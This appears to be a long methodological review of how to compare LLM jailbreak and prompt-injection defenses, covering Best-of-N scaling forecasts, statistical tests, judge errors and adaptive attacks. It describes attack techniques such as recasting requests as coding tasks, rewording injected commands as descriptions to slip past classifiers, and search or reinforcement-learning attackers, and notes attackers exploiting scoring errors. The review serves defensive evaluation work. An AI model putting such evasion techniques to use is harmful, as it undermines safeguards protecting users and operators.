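Direct prompting succeeded on fewer than 5% of requests for most models. The exceptions were models so weak that the full suite succeeded on nearly every request. A direct ASR of 2% is therefore almost useless for predicting the full suite's ASR, and a straight line fits the relation badly. Among the Llama 3 variants, the linear correlation was only 0.62.

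Direct ASR can rank models correctly even if it isn't linearly related to ASR under the full suite. If a model with a direct ASR of 3% usually has a higher full-suite ASR than a model with 1%, the ranking will usually be right, even though both numbers are far below the full-suite ASRs. Direct ASR plausibly predicts the order because a model that sometimes answers undisguised harmful requests has a weak tendency to refuse, which almost any attack can exploit.

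A small test can easily fail to distinguish a model that answers 1% of requests from one that answers 3%. If each request is an independent draw, the first model has an 82% chance of answering none of 20 requests, and the second has a 54% chance, so both score zero in 44% of such tests. The chance that both score zero falls to 13% with 50 requests and is negligible with 300.

This matches what Beyer and colleagues found when they varied the number of requests. Below 50, the embedding-space attack ranked the models better, because its success rates are well away from zero. From 50 upwards, direct prompting was better. They expect the threshold to rise as models become more robust, so 50 is a figure for the small models of early 2025 and not a general rule. (Even well above the threshold, the confidence intervals around such low rates are wide.)

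The correlation is high partly because the models ranged from ones that the full suite broke almost every time to ones with special robustness training. The same judges also scored both the proxies and the full suite, so if they wrongly flagged one model's harmless answers, both of its ASRs would rise and the agreement would look better than it was.

All the models had fewer than about 10 billion parameters, making them far smaller than today's leading models. The full suite also contained no attack designed to defeat a particular defense. No one appears to have directly replicated the study on larger models or with newer attacks.

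### Attacks that favor different models

A proxy can only predict attacks that exploit the same weaknesses. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that small models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were much better at refusing direct requests. But they tended to be more vulnerable to an attack that disguises the request in meaningful text, probably because they follow instructions better. If that attack dominated the full suite, using direct requests as the proxy could favor the wrong models.

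The problem is more serious for defenses built around a model, because two such defenses can fail for unrelated reasons. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them on Llama 3.1 8B. SAGE adds instructions telling the model to check the request for harm before answering. Llama Guard 3 is a separate classifier that blocks requests that look harmful before they reach the model. The table shows how many of 100 requests each attack succeeded on when given 100 attempts.

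| Attack | No defense | SAGE | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified request | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Random changes to the characters | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Request recast as a coding task | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Coding task with varied wording | 99 | 74 | 57 |

An evaluator whose small suite contained only the character attack would choose SAGE, by a margin of 13 requests, while one who used only the fixed coding task would choose Llama Guard 3, by 54. The defenses rank in the same order on the unmodified request as on the strongest attack, but the difference of two requests is too small to rely on.

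The absolute numbers depend on what counts as harm. When Zhang and colleagues counted only answers with usable detail, the number of requests that broke SAGE fell from 67 to 24. That is still more than the 13 that broke Llama Guard 3 under the looser standard, so SAGE remains the weaker defense against that attack.

Beyer and colleagues compared models whose resistance comes mostly from training, and a general readiness to refuse may affect all their scores. SAGE and Llama Guard 3 protected the same model, so that common cause was absent. The correlation of 0.94 is therefore good evidence that screening works for similar small models, but weak evidence that it works for choosing between a classifier and a self-check.

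### Forecasting many attempts from a few

An attacker can also keep repeating one attack. Best-of-N jailbreaking, which Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes random changes to the spelling and capitalization of a request until some version works. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes a pattern that appeared in separate studies of jailbreaks and of math and coding problems, in which the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts. If the pattern holds, an evaluator can measure the success rate over a few attempts and calculate it for larger numbers.

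To predict the ASR after many attempts, we need to know how the chance of success varies from request to request, as well as the average at one attempt. Suppose two defenses both have an ASR of 10% at one attempt. With the first, every request has a 10% chance of success each time, so 50 attempts break more than 99% of the requests. With the second, a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, so the ASR is still 10% after a million attempts.

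*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this variation with a Beta distribution, in a method called SABER. A Beta distribution describes a quantity between 0 and 1, here a request's chance θ of success per attempt, and has two parameters, α and β. The average chance is α/(α + β). When α is small, many requests have a chance very close to zero.

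Averaging (1 − θ)^N, a request's chance of surviving N independent attempts, over the Beta distribution gives the share of requests still unbroken. It is a product of N fractions:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1).

For large N the product is close to cN^(−α), where c depends on α and β but not on N. This gives the scaling law

ASR@N ≈ 1 − cN^(−α).

Making ten times as many attempts multiplies the share of unbroken requests by 10^(−α). About 40% of the previously unbroken requests will remain unbroken if α is 0.4, and about 79% will if α is 0.1.

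SABER's forecast has three steps:

1. Attack each request n times and count the successes.
2. Find the α and β that make those counts most probable. This step allows for chance, so a request with no successes in n attempts doesn't have to have θ = 0.
3. Start from the measured ASR@n and extend it with the estimated α:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Feng and colleagues call this the anchored estimator, because the measured value fixes the starting point and c drops out. For example, if 100 attempts break 60% of the requests and α is 0.4, then 1,000 attempts should break 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or about 84%.

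The naive alternative treats each request's observed attack success rate as its true one, which is inaccurate when successes are rare. If each attempt on a request has a 0.5% chance of success, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts will all fail. The naive method then predicts that further attempts will never succeed, although the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 99%.

Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on 159 harmful requests, using three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. They made 10,000 real attempts per request, so they could check the forecasts against the true figures. When they forecast ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts, the anchored estimator was wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average and the naive method by 12.04. The anchored estimator's largest error was 6.05 points, when it predicted 82.54% and the true figure was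 88.59%. Most of its errors were underestimates like this one, which make a model look safer than it is.

The same formula can be inverted to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given ASR. Using data from 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues estimated that one attack would need 466 attempts to reach an ASR of 95%, and the true number was 484. Two other estimates were 382 (true value 320) and 197 (true value 223).

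The method doesn't need many attempts on each request if there are enough requests. Feng and colleagues simulated different ways of dividing 10,000 attempts among requests, and estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests.

### Rankings that cross as attempts grow

Two defenses with different values of α can change places as the number of attempts grows. Take an invented defense A with α = 0.4 and β = 20, and a defense B with α = 0.1 and β = 1. Their ASRs, calculated with the exact product, are:

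| Attempts per request | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 9% |
| 10 | 15% | 25% |
| 35 | 33% | 33% |
| 100 | 51% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 52% |

A looks more than four times as safe as B at one attempt and is still clearly ahead at ten. The curves meet at about 35 attempts, and by 1,000 the share of requests on which A has failed is 27 percentage points higher than B's.

A rarely fails on any single attempt, but only about 23% of its requests are almost impossible to break, with a chance of success below one in a thousand per attempt. B looks bad at first because 7% of its requests succeed more than half the time. But half of its requests have a chance below one in a thousand, and repeated attempts break those slowly.

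Ten attempts are enough to reveal the problem if the evaluator looks at the counts for each request as well as the total. With the correct values of α, the anchored estimator predicts from those ten attempts that A's ASR will reach 87% and B's 53% at 1,000. The figure for A is eight points too high because the scaling law is inaccurate when N is small compared with β. (Without an anchor, the law gives A an impossible ASR of −31% at ten attempts.) Feng and colleagues provide a correction for such cases, but even the uncorrected forecast shows that A will do worse than B at 1,000.

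Feng and colleagues point out a reversal between attacks, not defenses. On GPT-4.1-mini, a trained model that writes additions to the request had a higher ASR than random spelling changes at one attempt, but a lower ASR by 15 attempts.

In their results, the ranking of two models also reverses as the number of attempts grows, though they don't discuss it. Under the random spelling changes, scored by one of the judges, the fitted parameters imply an ASR at one attempt of about 15% for GPT-4.1-mini and 5% for Llama 3.1 8B. At 1,000 attempts, the measured ASRs were 92.6% for GPT-4.1-mini and 97.6% for Llama. An evaluator making single attempts would therefore have rated Llama three times as safe, even though it was broken more often at 1,000. The fitted curves cross at roughly 50 attempts. With the other judge, the two models had nearly equal ASRs at 1,000 attempts, so the size of the reversal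 depends on the judge.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest a similar reversal between actual defenses. Against the coding attack on Llama 3.1 8B, SAGE had an ASR of 4.7% at one attempt, 27.9% at ten and 67% at 100. A gate that tidied the text and then screened it with another classifier, WildGuard, had ASRs of 26.3%, 52.9% and 58%. These results may come from separate rounds of experiments, which Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing. The order at 100 attempts is also uncertain because the difference of nine requests is within the noise, but SAGE's lead of more than 20 percentage points at one attempt had clearly disappeared.

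The two designs respond differently to repetition. A classifier that gives the same input the same verdict resembles defense B, because it blocks a repeated prompt either every time or never. When Zhang and colleagues sent each coded request 100 times, Llama Guard 3 blocked every copy of 86 requests, passed every copy of ten, and gave mixed results on only four. SAGE, which has the protected model judge the request and answer it in one continuous response, is closer to defense A, because each attempt gives the model another chance to misjudge the request.

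Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. They compared SAGE with SelfDefend, which uses a separate model, always at temperature zero, to judge whether a request is harmful. When the protected model, Llama 3.1 8B, also ran at temperature zero, 100 attempts broke 16 requests under SAGE and 13 under SelfDefend. At temperature 1, they broke 59 under SAGE and 21 under SelfDefend. Without a defense, the number rose only from 83 to 96, so the extra randomness hurt SAGE much more than the model alone.

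A test at temperature zero would therefore have made the two defenses look nearly equal. The full suite of Beyer and colleagues used only the most likely answer to each of its 727 prompts, so it would largely miss this weakness as well. A method could predict the results of such a suite accurately and still not predict what an attacker achieves by resending a prompt at normal temperature.

### How far the forecasts reach

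The Beta distribution is an assumption that doesn't always fit. Feng and colleagues tested the fit on their 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Nine passed, one was borderline and two failed. The two that failed had unusually many requests that almost always succeeded or almost never did. Their forecasts were still within 2.3 points, while the borderline case produced the error of 6.05.

Zhang and colleagues had less success when they fitted a modified version to the coding attack against SAGE. This version allowed for some requests being unbreakable and used a simpler fitting method. On Llama 3.1 8B it gave an ASR of 55.3% at 100 attempts, but the measured value was 67%. The curve missed the data it was fitted to, so they were right not to draw conclusions from it about larger numbers of attempts. The anchored estimator starts from the measured value, so it can't miss that value,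 but an incorrect α would still make its forecast wrong.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the scaling law itself. He made 10,000 attempts per request on two small Qwen models and found that α, estimated from neighboring points on the curve, wasn't constant but rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. He proposes a log-normal law, in which the logarithm of a request's chance of success follows a bell curve. This distribution has fewer nearly impossible requests than a Beta distribution, so the share of unbroken requests eventually falls faster than any fixed power of N.

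Biroli fitted both laws to at most 100 attempts and extrapolated them to 10,000. SABER's Beta law was typically wrong about the unbroken share by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other, while the log-normal law was wrong by a factor of 1.2 on both. On the smaller model, the two laws were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and diverged only when fewer than one request in 1,000 remained unbroken, where a factor of 1.7 hardly changes the ASR. This is consistent with SABER's good results at 1,000 attempts, but it is a reason not to use the Beta law to forecast a hundred times beyond the data.

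These experiments differ from ordinary jailbreaking because Biroli mostly added random noise to the model's internal representation of the request instead of changing the text. When people checked a sample of the answers that the main judge had flagged, they found only 14% of them harmful. Biroli therefore repeated the forecasts with a stricter judge, and the log-normal law was again more accurate.

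Biroli's model supports the idea that rankings can cross. If two defenses have the same average difficulty, the one whose requests vary more in difficulty does worse against a few attempts and better against many. A and B in the invented example differ in a similar way, so the crossing doesn't depend on the Beta distribution.

The more accurate forecast also isn't always better for ranking models. Feng and colleagues' results allow six comparisons between GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, one for each combination of attack and judge. At 1,000 attempts, SABER's forecasts ranked the safer model first in five of them. The naive forecasts ranked it first in all six, although their average error was seven times as large. In the comparison that SABER got wrong, the naive method underestimated the two ASRs by 21.6 and 22.6 points, so its errors nearly cancelled. SABER underestimated one ASR by six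 points and overestimated the other by about one. The true ASRs were only 0.6 points apart, so this case is weak evidence against SABER.

### Attackers who learn

All these forecasts assume that attempts are independent and that a request's chance of success stays the same. These assumptions fit an attacker who makes random changes to a prompt and ignores the replies, but not one who uses each reply to improve the next prompt.

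Suppose a request has a 1% chance of success on the first attempt. If every attempt is independent and has that same chance, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 18%. If the attacker learns enough from each failure to add one percentage point to the next attempt's chance, it is 90%. A forecast that ignored this learning would therefore predict 18% instead of 90%. Learning could also reverse a ranking, because attackers may learn more about what to change from one defense's refusals than from another's.

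Automated attacks already work this way. The attack in *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) bases new prompts on the scores of earlier ones. On one model, it succeeded on 40% of requests within ten attempts and 90% within 100, although direct requests never succeeded. Independent attempts could produce the same two percentages, so they alone don't prove that learning caused the increase. Biroli excludes such attacks from his model and names GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR as examples. Those three make up half of the suite that Beyer and colleagues tried to predict.

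Attempts can also fail to be independent because they are too similar. In an early version of their experiment, Zhang and colleagues sent an identical prompt 100 times to a model at temperature zero, so the 100 attempts were practically one attempt repeated. They then raised the temperature and checked what share of the responses to each request were different. In the main tests of the corrected experiment, this share was typically 97% or more. A low share can be legitimate when a classifier returns the same standard refusal every time, so it is worth checking the cause before discarding the result.

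SABER can help an evaluator compare defenses against an attacker who repeats a fixed procedure, if the attempts really differ. An attacker who adapts the procedure to the model's replies, or designs it for a particular defense from the start, may succeed far sooner than forecast.

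## How many test inputs an early comparison needs

A small suite's score can be wrong because the attacks are weak or because the test inputs are unusually easy or hard. Testing more inputs reduces only the second kind of error. Croce and Hein attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and the attack with the fewest queries still misordered 116 of their 300 pairs of defenses.

### The standard error

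Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the inputs in a test as a random draw from an endless supply of similar ones. A score is then an estimate of what the model would get on all of them, and the standard error is the typical size of the miss. If a defense survives on a share p of n inputs,

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

At 60% robust accuracy on 1,000 images, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 57% to 63%. With 10,000 images the standard error is 0.5 points, so ten times the computation makes the score only about three times as precise.

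When two defenses are tested on separate samples, the error in both scores adds to the error in the difference. The standard error of the difference is √(1.55² + 1.55²), or 2.2 points. Their scores must differ by 1.96 times that, about 4.3 points, to be significant at the usual 5% level, at which two equally robust defenses would show a gap that large in only one comparison in 20.

Tests of language models are usually much smaller. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the common sets of harmful requests contain 100 to 500 each, and that some researchers use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 42% to 58%. Few papers mention this uncertainty. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) reviews three years of jailbreak papers that report an ASR and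 finds statistical tests in only about 5% of them.

### Testing both defenses on the same inputs

Evaluators can detect much smaller gaps if they attack both defenses on the same inputs and compare the results one input at a time. Here is an invented result for 1,000 images:

| | B survives | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A survives | 590 | 30 |
| A fails | 10 | 370 |

Defense A has a robust accuracy of 62% and defense B has 60%. The two defenses had the same result on 960 of the images, so only the other 40 help to decide which is better. If the defenses were equally robust, each of those 40 would be as likely to favor one as the other, and a split of 30 to 10 would be surprising.

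McNemar's test measures how surprising. With b and c as the two kinds of disagreement,

z = (b − c)/√(b + c),

which here is 20/√40, or 3.2. A gap this large would occur by chance about once in 600 comparisons of equally robust defenses. An unpaired test, which uses only the totals of 62% and 60%, gives z = 0.9, and chance alone would produce such a gap more than a third of the time. Pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 2.2 points to 0.6. To get the same precision from separate samples, the evaluator would need about 12 times as many images.

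The strength of the evidence depends on more than the size of the lead. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) contrasts a split of 11 to 1 with one of 25 to 15. The first model leads by ten inputs in both cases, but z is 2.9 in the first case and 1.6 in the second, which is too low to be significant.

When there are few disagreements, the version of the test can also matter. The formula above is an approximation. The "exact" version, which adds up coin-toss probabilities, is too conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared the two in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, using 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The exact test's false alarm rate should be at most 5%, but it never exceeded 3.7%, and the test missed more real differences as a result. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability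 of the observed split from the exact test's two-sided p-value (the probability of a gap at least as large by chance). On medical data with a split of 16 to 6, the exact test gave 0.053 and the mid-p test 0.035, so only the mid-p result was significant at the 5% level.

Pairing requires a record of the outcome on every input, but researchers often publish only totals. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues suggest releasing each new set of requests with a small fixed subset for quick experiments, and using the full set for final claims. If everyone used the same subset, later researchers could compare their defenses with earlier ones request by request. Beyer and colleagues also warn that people might come to accept results on the subset as sufficient.

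### Working out the number in advance

Miller gives a general formula for the number of inputs a paired comparison needs. For outcomes that are either success or failure, with one attempt per input, it reduces to approximately

n ≈ 7.84d/δ²,

where d is the share of inputs on which the defenses differ and δ is the gap the evaluator wants to detect. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size δ if it exists. This chance is called the power of the test.

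If two defenses are tested on the same inputs and their results differ on 4% of them, detecting a gap of one percentage point takes 7.84 × 0.04/0.01², or about 3,100, test inputs. With separate samples, it would take about 37,600 inputs per defense at 60% robust accuracy, far more than the CIFAR-10 test set contains.

| Share of inputs on which the defenses differ | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 5 points |
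|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3,100 | 780 | – |
| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 630 |

(The dash marks an impossible case, since defenses that differ on 4% of inputs can't be five points apart.)

The evaluator doesn't know d beforehand but can estimate it from the first few hundred inputs. d tends to be small for two versions of the same defense and large for defenses that work in different ways. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows in simulations that power rises with the size of the test set, the size of the gap and how often the two models agree.

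Inverting the formula gives the gap that a test of a given size can detect. Suppose two language models differ on 20% of requests. With 100 requests, the evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 12.5 points. With 300 requests, the detectable gap falls to about seven points. Small sets therefore can't reliably rank models with similar results, but they can show that an attack almost always breaks one model and almost never breaks another, as Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues concede.

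All these formulas assume that the inputs are independent. Many jailbreak sets violate this assumption because they contain the same request in several disguises. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) made 6,406 jailbreak prompts from 720 requests for *BELLS-O*, a comparison of 33 systems that screen prompts and answers for harm. A system that recognizes a request in one disguise is more likely to recognize it in another, so these prompts provide less information than 6,406 unrelated ones would. The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which treats each group of related inputs as a unit. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

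### No successes in a hundred attempts

When an attack succeeds on none of the test inputs, p = 0 and the ordinary formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator were certain that the attack could never work. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes this problem and shows that the ordinary interval is also too narrow on average. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time.

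A better bound is the highest true success rate at which zero successes would still be plausible. If the rate is p, the chance of no success on n requests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a p of about 3/n. Zero successes on 100 requests are therefore compatible with a true ASR of up to about 3%, and lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 requests without a success. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a standard alternative that works near 0% and 100%. It gives a slightly higher limit of 3.7% for zero successes in 100, mainly because it is two-sided.

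Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) ran a typical comparison in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. They used about 100 requests to test two ways of training models to resist jailbreaks, and one method had an attack success rate of 0% on two models under static attacks. A rival that failed on four of the same 100 requests would look worse, but when two equally good defenses differ on four requests, there is a one in eight chance that all four favor the same defense, so the test couldn't separate them. Zeros also produce ties, which is why direct prompting needs at least 50 requests to rank models well.

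The 3% limit applies only to the attacks in the suite and to requests like those in the test. A stronger attack might succeed on all 100 requests.

### The best of many candidates

Picking the highest score from a large group favors defenses that were lucky with the test inputs and those that the suite is bad at attacking. Suppose ten defenses all have a true robust accuracy of 60% under the small suite, and the evaluator tests each on its own sample of 1,000 images. The highest of the ten scores will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, or about 62.4%. With 100 such defenses, it will be almost 64%.

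Using the same images for every defense reduces this inflation, because an easy sample then raises all the scores together. If each pair of defenses has different results on 4% of the images, the best-scoring of ten defenses will on average score only about 60.7%. The evaluator can remove the remaining inflation by testing the winner again on new images. Running the full suite on the old images would leave some of it in the score.

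Comparing many defenses also produces more false alarms. Ten defenses make 45 pairs, so about two pairs will appear significantly different at the 5% level even if all ten defenses are equally good. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For 45 pairs the threshold becomes 0.11%, so the 30 to 10 split above, with a p-value of about 0.16%, would no longer be significant.

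Some published results would survive a correction for multiple comparisons. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much a guardrail contributes to a model's refusals, used McNemar's test on 100 paired prompts at a time, and its largest significant p-value was about 0.00001. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, used unpaired tests and did not correct for the 30 results in its main table. The paper says so and calls the table's highlighting descriptive, but a reader who treats every highlighted number as a finding will probably believe one or two that are due to chance.

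### Defenses that behave randomly

With a randomized defense, or a language model at normal temperature, the randomness of each attempt is a second source of noise. Miller separates the variance of a score, which is the square of its standard error, into two parts:

variance = (V + W/K)/n.

V is the variance in the chance of success across inputs, W is the average variance of the result on a single input, and K is the number of times the evaluator runs each input before averaging the results. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Running each input twice then cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap between two models from 13.2 points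 to 7.5.

The evaluator has to average the repetitions for each input. Counting an input as broken if any repetition fails measures ASR@K instead, which may rank the defenses differently. Treating 198 questions with ten answers each as 1,980 independent results would also be a mistake.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness, but Miller advises against it because it changes the model under test. It can also make the score noisier. For example, if the chances of success on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, temperature zero changes each chance to either 0 or 1, and V rises from 1/12 to 1/4.

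### When the judge is wrong

Adding more requests doesn't remove the judge's errors, just as it doesn't correct a weak suite's overestimate of robustness. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues found a case where judge errors changed the outcome of a comparison. OpenAI had published results for its o1 model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests, scored once by an automated judge and once by people.

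| | o1 resisted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated judge | 87.5% | 78.9% | 8.6 points | 0.004 |
| Human labels | 92% | 90% | 2 points | 0.38 |

The judge made both models look less safe than they were, by 11.1 points for Claude but only 4.5 for o1, so it accounted for most of o1's lead. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues had to use an unpaired test and read the automated scores off a chart, so those scores are approximate. A paired test might have found the two-point gap significant, but the other six and a half points would still have come from the judge's error. Testing ten times as many requests with the same judge would have made things worse, because z would have risen from 2.9 to about 9 and the exaggerated lead would have looked beyond doubt.

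Judges can differ this much even on closely related models. The same study compared two common judges on more than five million answers, and the gap between their ASRs varied by model, reaching 24% on some. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could add up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful answers that a judge missed. If half of all attacks really succeed, a 24-point increase would lower a model's measured ASR by 12 points.

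Having people check a sample of the answers from each defense makes a correction possible:

true rate = ASR × (share of flagged answers that are harmful) + (1 − ASR) × (share of unflagged answers that are harmful).

In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two equally vulnerable models had ASRs of 0.60 and 0.46. For the first model, 75% of flagged answers and 12.5% of unflagged answers were harmful, so its corrected rate is 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.125 = 0.50. The same calculation gives 0.50 for the second model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses only the first term of the formula, because its human labels cover only flagged answers. Here that would give 0.45 and 0.38, and the second model would still look safer.

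The check also has sampling error. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues suggest reading about 100 answers for each new attack or defense. In this example, 100 randomly chosen answers per model would give each corrected rate a standard error of about four points, so the two models would have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. A sample of this size is large enough to detect a badly biased judge but too small to rank two similar defenses.

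When an attack gets many attempts at each request, even a judge that makes few mistakes can greatly inflate the measured success rate. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a model that never gives a harmful one will have an ASR@100 of about 63%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request. If a quarter of flagged answers are really harmful and the judge's mistakes are independent, there is a 75% chance that a single flagged answer is a mistake, but only about a 6% chance that ten flagged answers all are. Mistakes on the same request are often not independent, though, so someone still needs to read some of the answers.

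## How adaptive attacks overturn an early comparison

Testing more inputs makes a score more precise, but it can't show how a defense would fare against an attack built by someone who has studied it. Researchers who built such attacks have broken most of the defenses they chose, and in some comparisons the defense with the best early score had the largest drop.

### What makes an attack adaptive

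An adaptive attack is tailored to the defense being tested. A person can read how the defense works and design an attack around it, or a program can send attempts to the defended model and use the results to choose the next ones. A list of known jailbreak prompts is a static attack, whether it has 100 prompts or 10,000, because it stays the same when the evaluator switches defenses.

AutoAttack counts as static because its procedure is the same for every model. But with language models, researchers usually call an attack adaptive if it optimizes its prompts against the defended system, even when nobody has redesigned it for that defense. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this looser definition. Its static attacker writes an injection before the agent starts work and never queries the agent, while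 its adaptive attacker watches what the agent does and revises the injection. "Adaptive" can therefore describe an attack by an off-the-shelf program that uses feedback or one by an expert who has spent weeks on a single defense.

Adaptive attackers usually get both feedback and extra attempts. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) tried to separate their effects in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. They tested each defense with one fixed prompt for each of 300 harmful requests, then let another language model write its own prompts, with up to ten attempts per request.

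| Defense on Qwen 2.5 7B | ASR, one fixed prompt | ASR, up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Self-reminder (adds a safety note after the user's message) | 23.3% | 60.3% |
| Spotlighting (marks the message as data, not instructions) | 20.3% | 56.7% |
| Layered (does both, then has the model review its answer) | 9.7% | 45.0% |

In another test, on a sample of 100 requests, the attacker could not see the model's replies and was told only that each attempt had failed. It still succeeded on 70 requests with no defense and 41 under the layered defense, close to the rates in the last column. Most of the increase therefore came from trying more prompts, and a static suite with ten varied prompts per request might have revealed much of it.

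The defenses kept the same order on Qwen. On Llama 3.1 8B, spotlighting and the self-reminder swapped places, but the static test had separated them by only three requests out of 300 (7.0% and 8.0%), so their order in that test was already unreliable.

### Why the lowest static score can mislead

Defense designers usually know which attacks evaluators will run. They collect published jailbreaks and injections and train a model or a classifier until it resists them. A low static ASR can then mean that the defense has removed a weakness or only that it recognizes those attacks, and an early ranking doesn't distinguish between the two.

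He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to resist injections, using examples from an automated attacker that had settled on two templates. The model got better at resisting the attacks it had trained on, but the success rate of an attack family it hadn't seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. An adaptive search then succeeded on 40.0% of cases, compared with 57.5% without any defense, so the training helped, but far less than the results on familiar attacks suggested.

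Classifiers that screen text for injections have a similar weakness. Their training examples are mostly written as commands, so an attacker can reword the same instruction as a description or a routine note. The classifier finds no command and lets the text through, but the agent may still act on it.

The more a defense relies on recognizing known attacks, the more its performance tends to drop when the attacker stops using familiar wording, which can change how the defenses rank.

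### Thirteen image defenses

Researchers first learned this lesson with image classifiers. By 2020 nearly all new defense papers included some adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defenses from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them, even though almost all had faced attacks that their designers called adaptive.

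One common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses, and concluded that attacks need to be tuned to each defense.

One defense adds random noise to a picture and flags it as adversarial if the classifier's scores change in an unusual way. Standard attacks tend to produce pictures that are either much more or much less sensitive to noise than ordinary ones, so the defense catches them. Running those attacks for longer would probably not have helped. Tramèr and colleagues instead perturbed the target picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 17%, and to zero when they also averaged over the noise.

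Another defense combined several models, four loss terms and a detector. Its designers had attacked every component at once and failed to break it. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that only one of the four terms had much effect on the result. They reduced accuracy to 1% by attacking that term and imitating the scores of ordinary pictures to get past the detector.

Adding k-winners-take-all to an adversarially trained network gave 50.0% robust accuracy in the original evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed the network's misleading gradients by averaging over 20,000 small changes to the image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. The addition had made the network less robust than adversarial training alone. They found the same with many other defenses that designers had combined with adversarial training. Anyone who used the designers' attacks to compare the networks with and without the new component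 would have chosen the less robust network.

Ensemble Everything Everywhere later followed the same pattern.

### Twelve language-model defenses

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did much the same for language models. They attacked twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using four families of attack:

- Gradient attacks use the model's gradients to choose text that makes a harmful response more likely. Nasr and colleagues consider them unreliable for language models and used them on only one defense.
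- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model. It makes five attempts per session, reading the output and a score after each, and the training favors whatever scored best over 32 sessions.
- Search keeps a pool of promising attacks and asks a language model to rewrite them, for up to 800 queries per task.
- People attack by hand. More than 500 entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

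Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defense. The attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 90% for most of the twelve defenses, although most had rates near zero in their original evaluations. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching (repeating the user's request after the untrusted text), while search-based attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The ASR for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2% to 96%. The researchers checked the successes by hand because an automated attacker can learn to exploit errors in the scoring program without defeating the defense.

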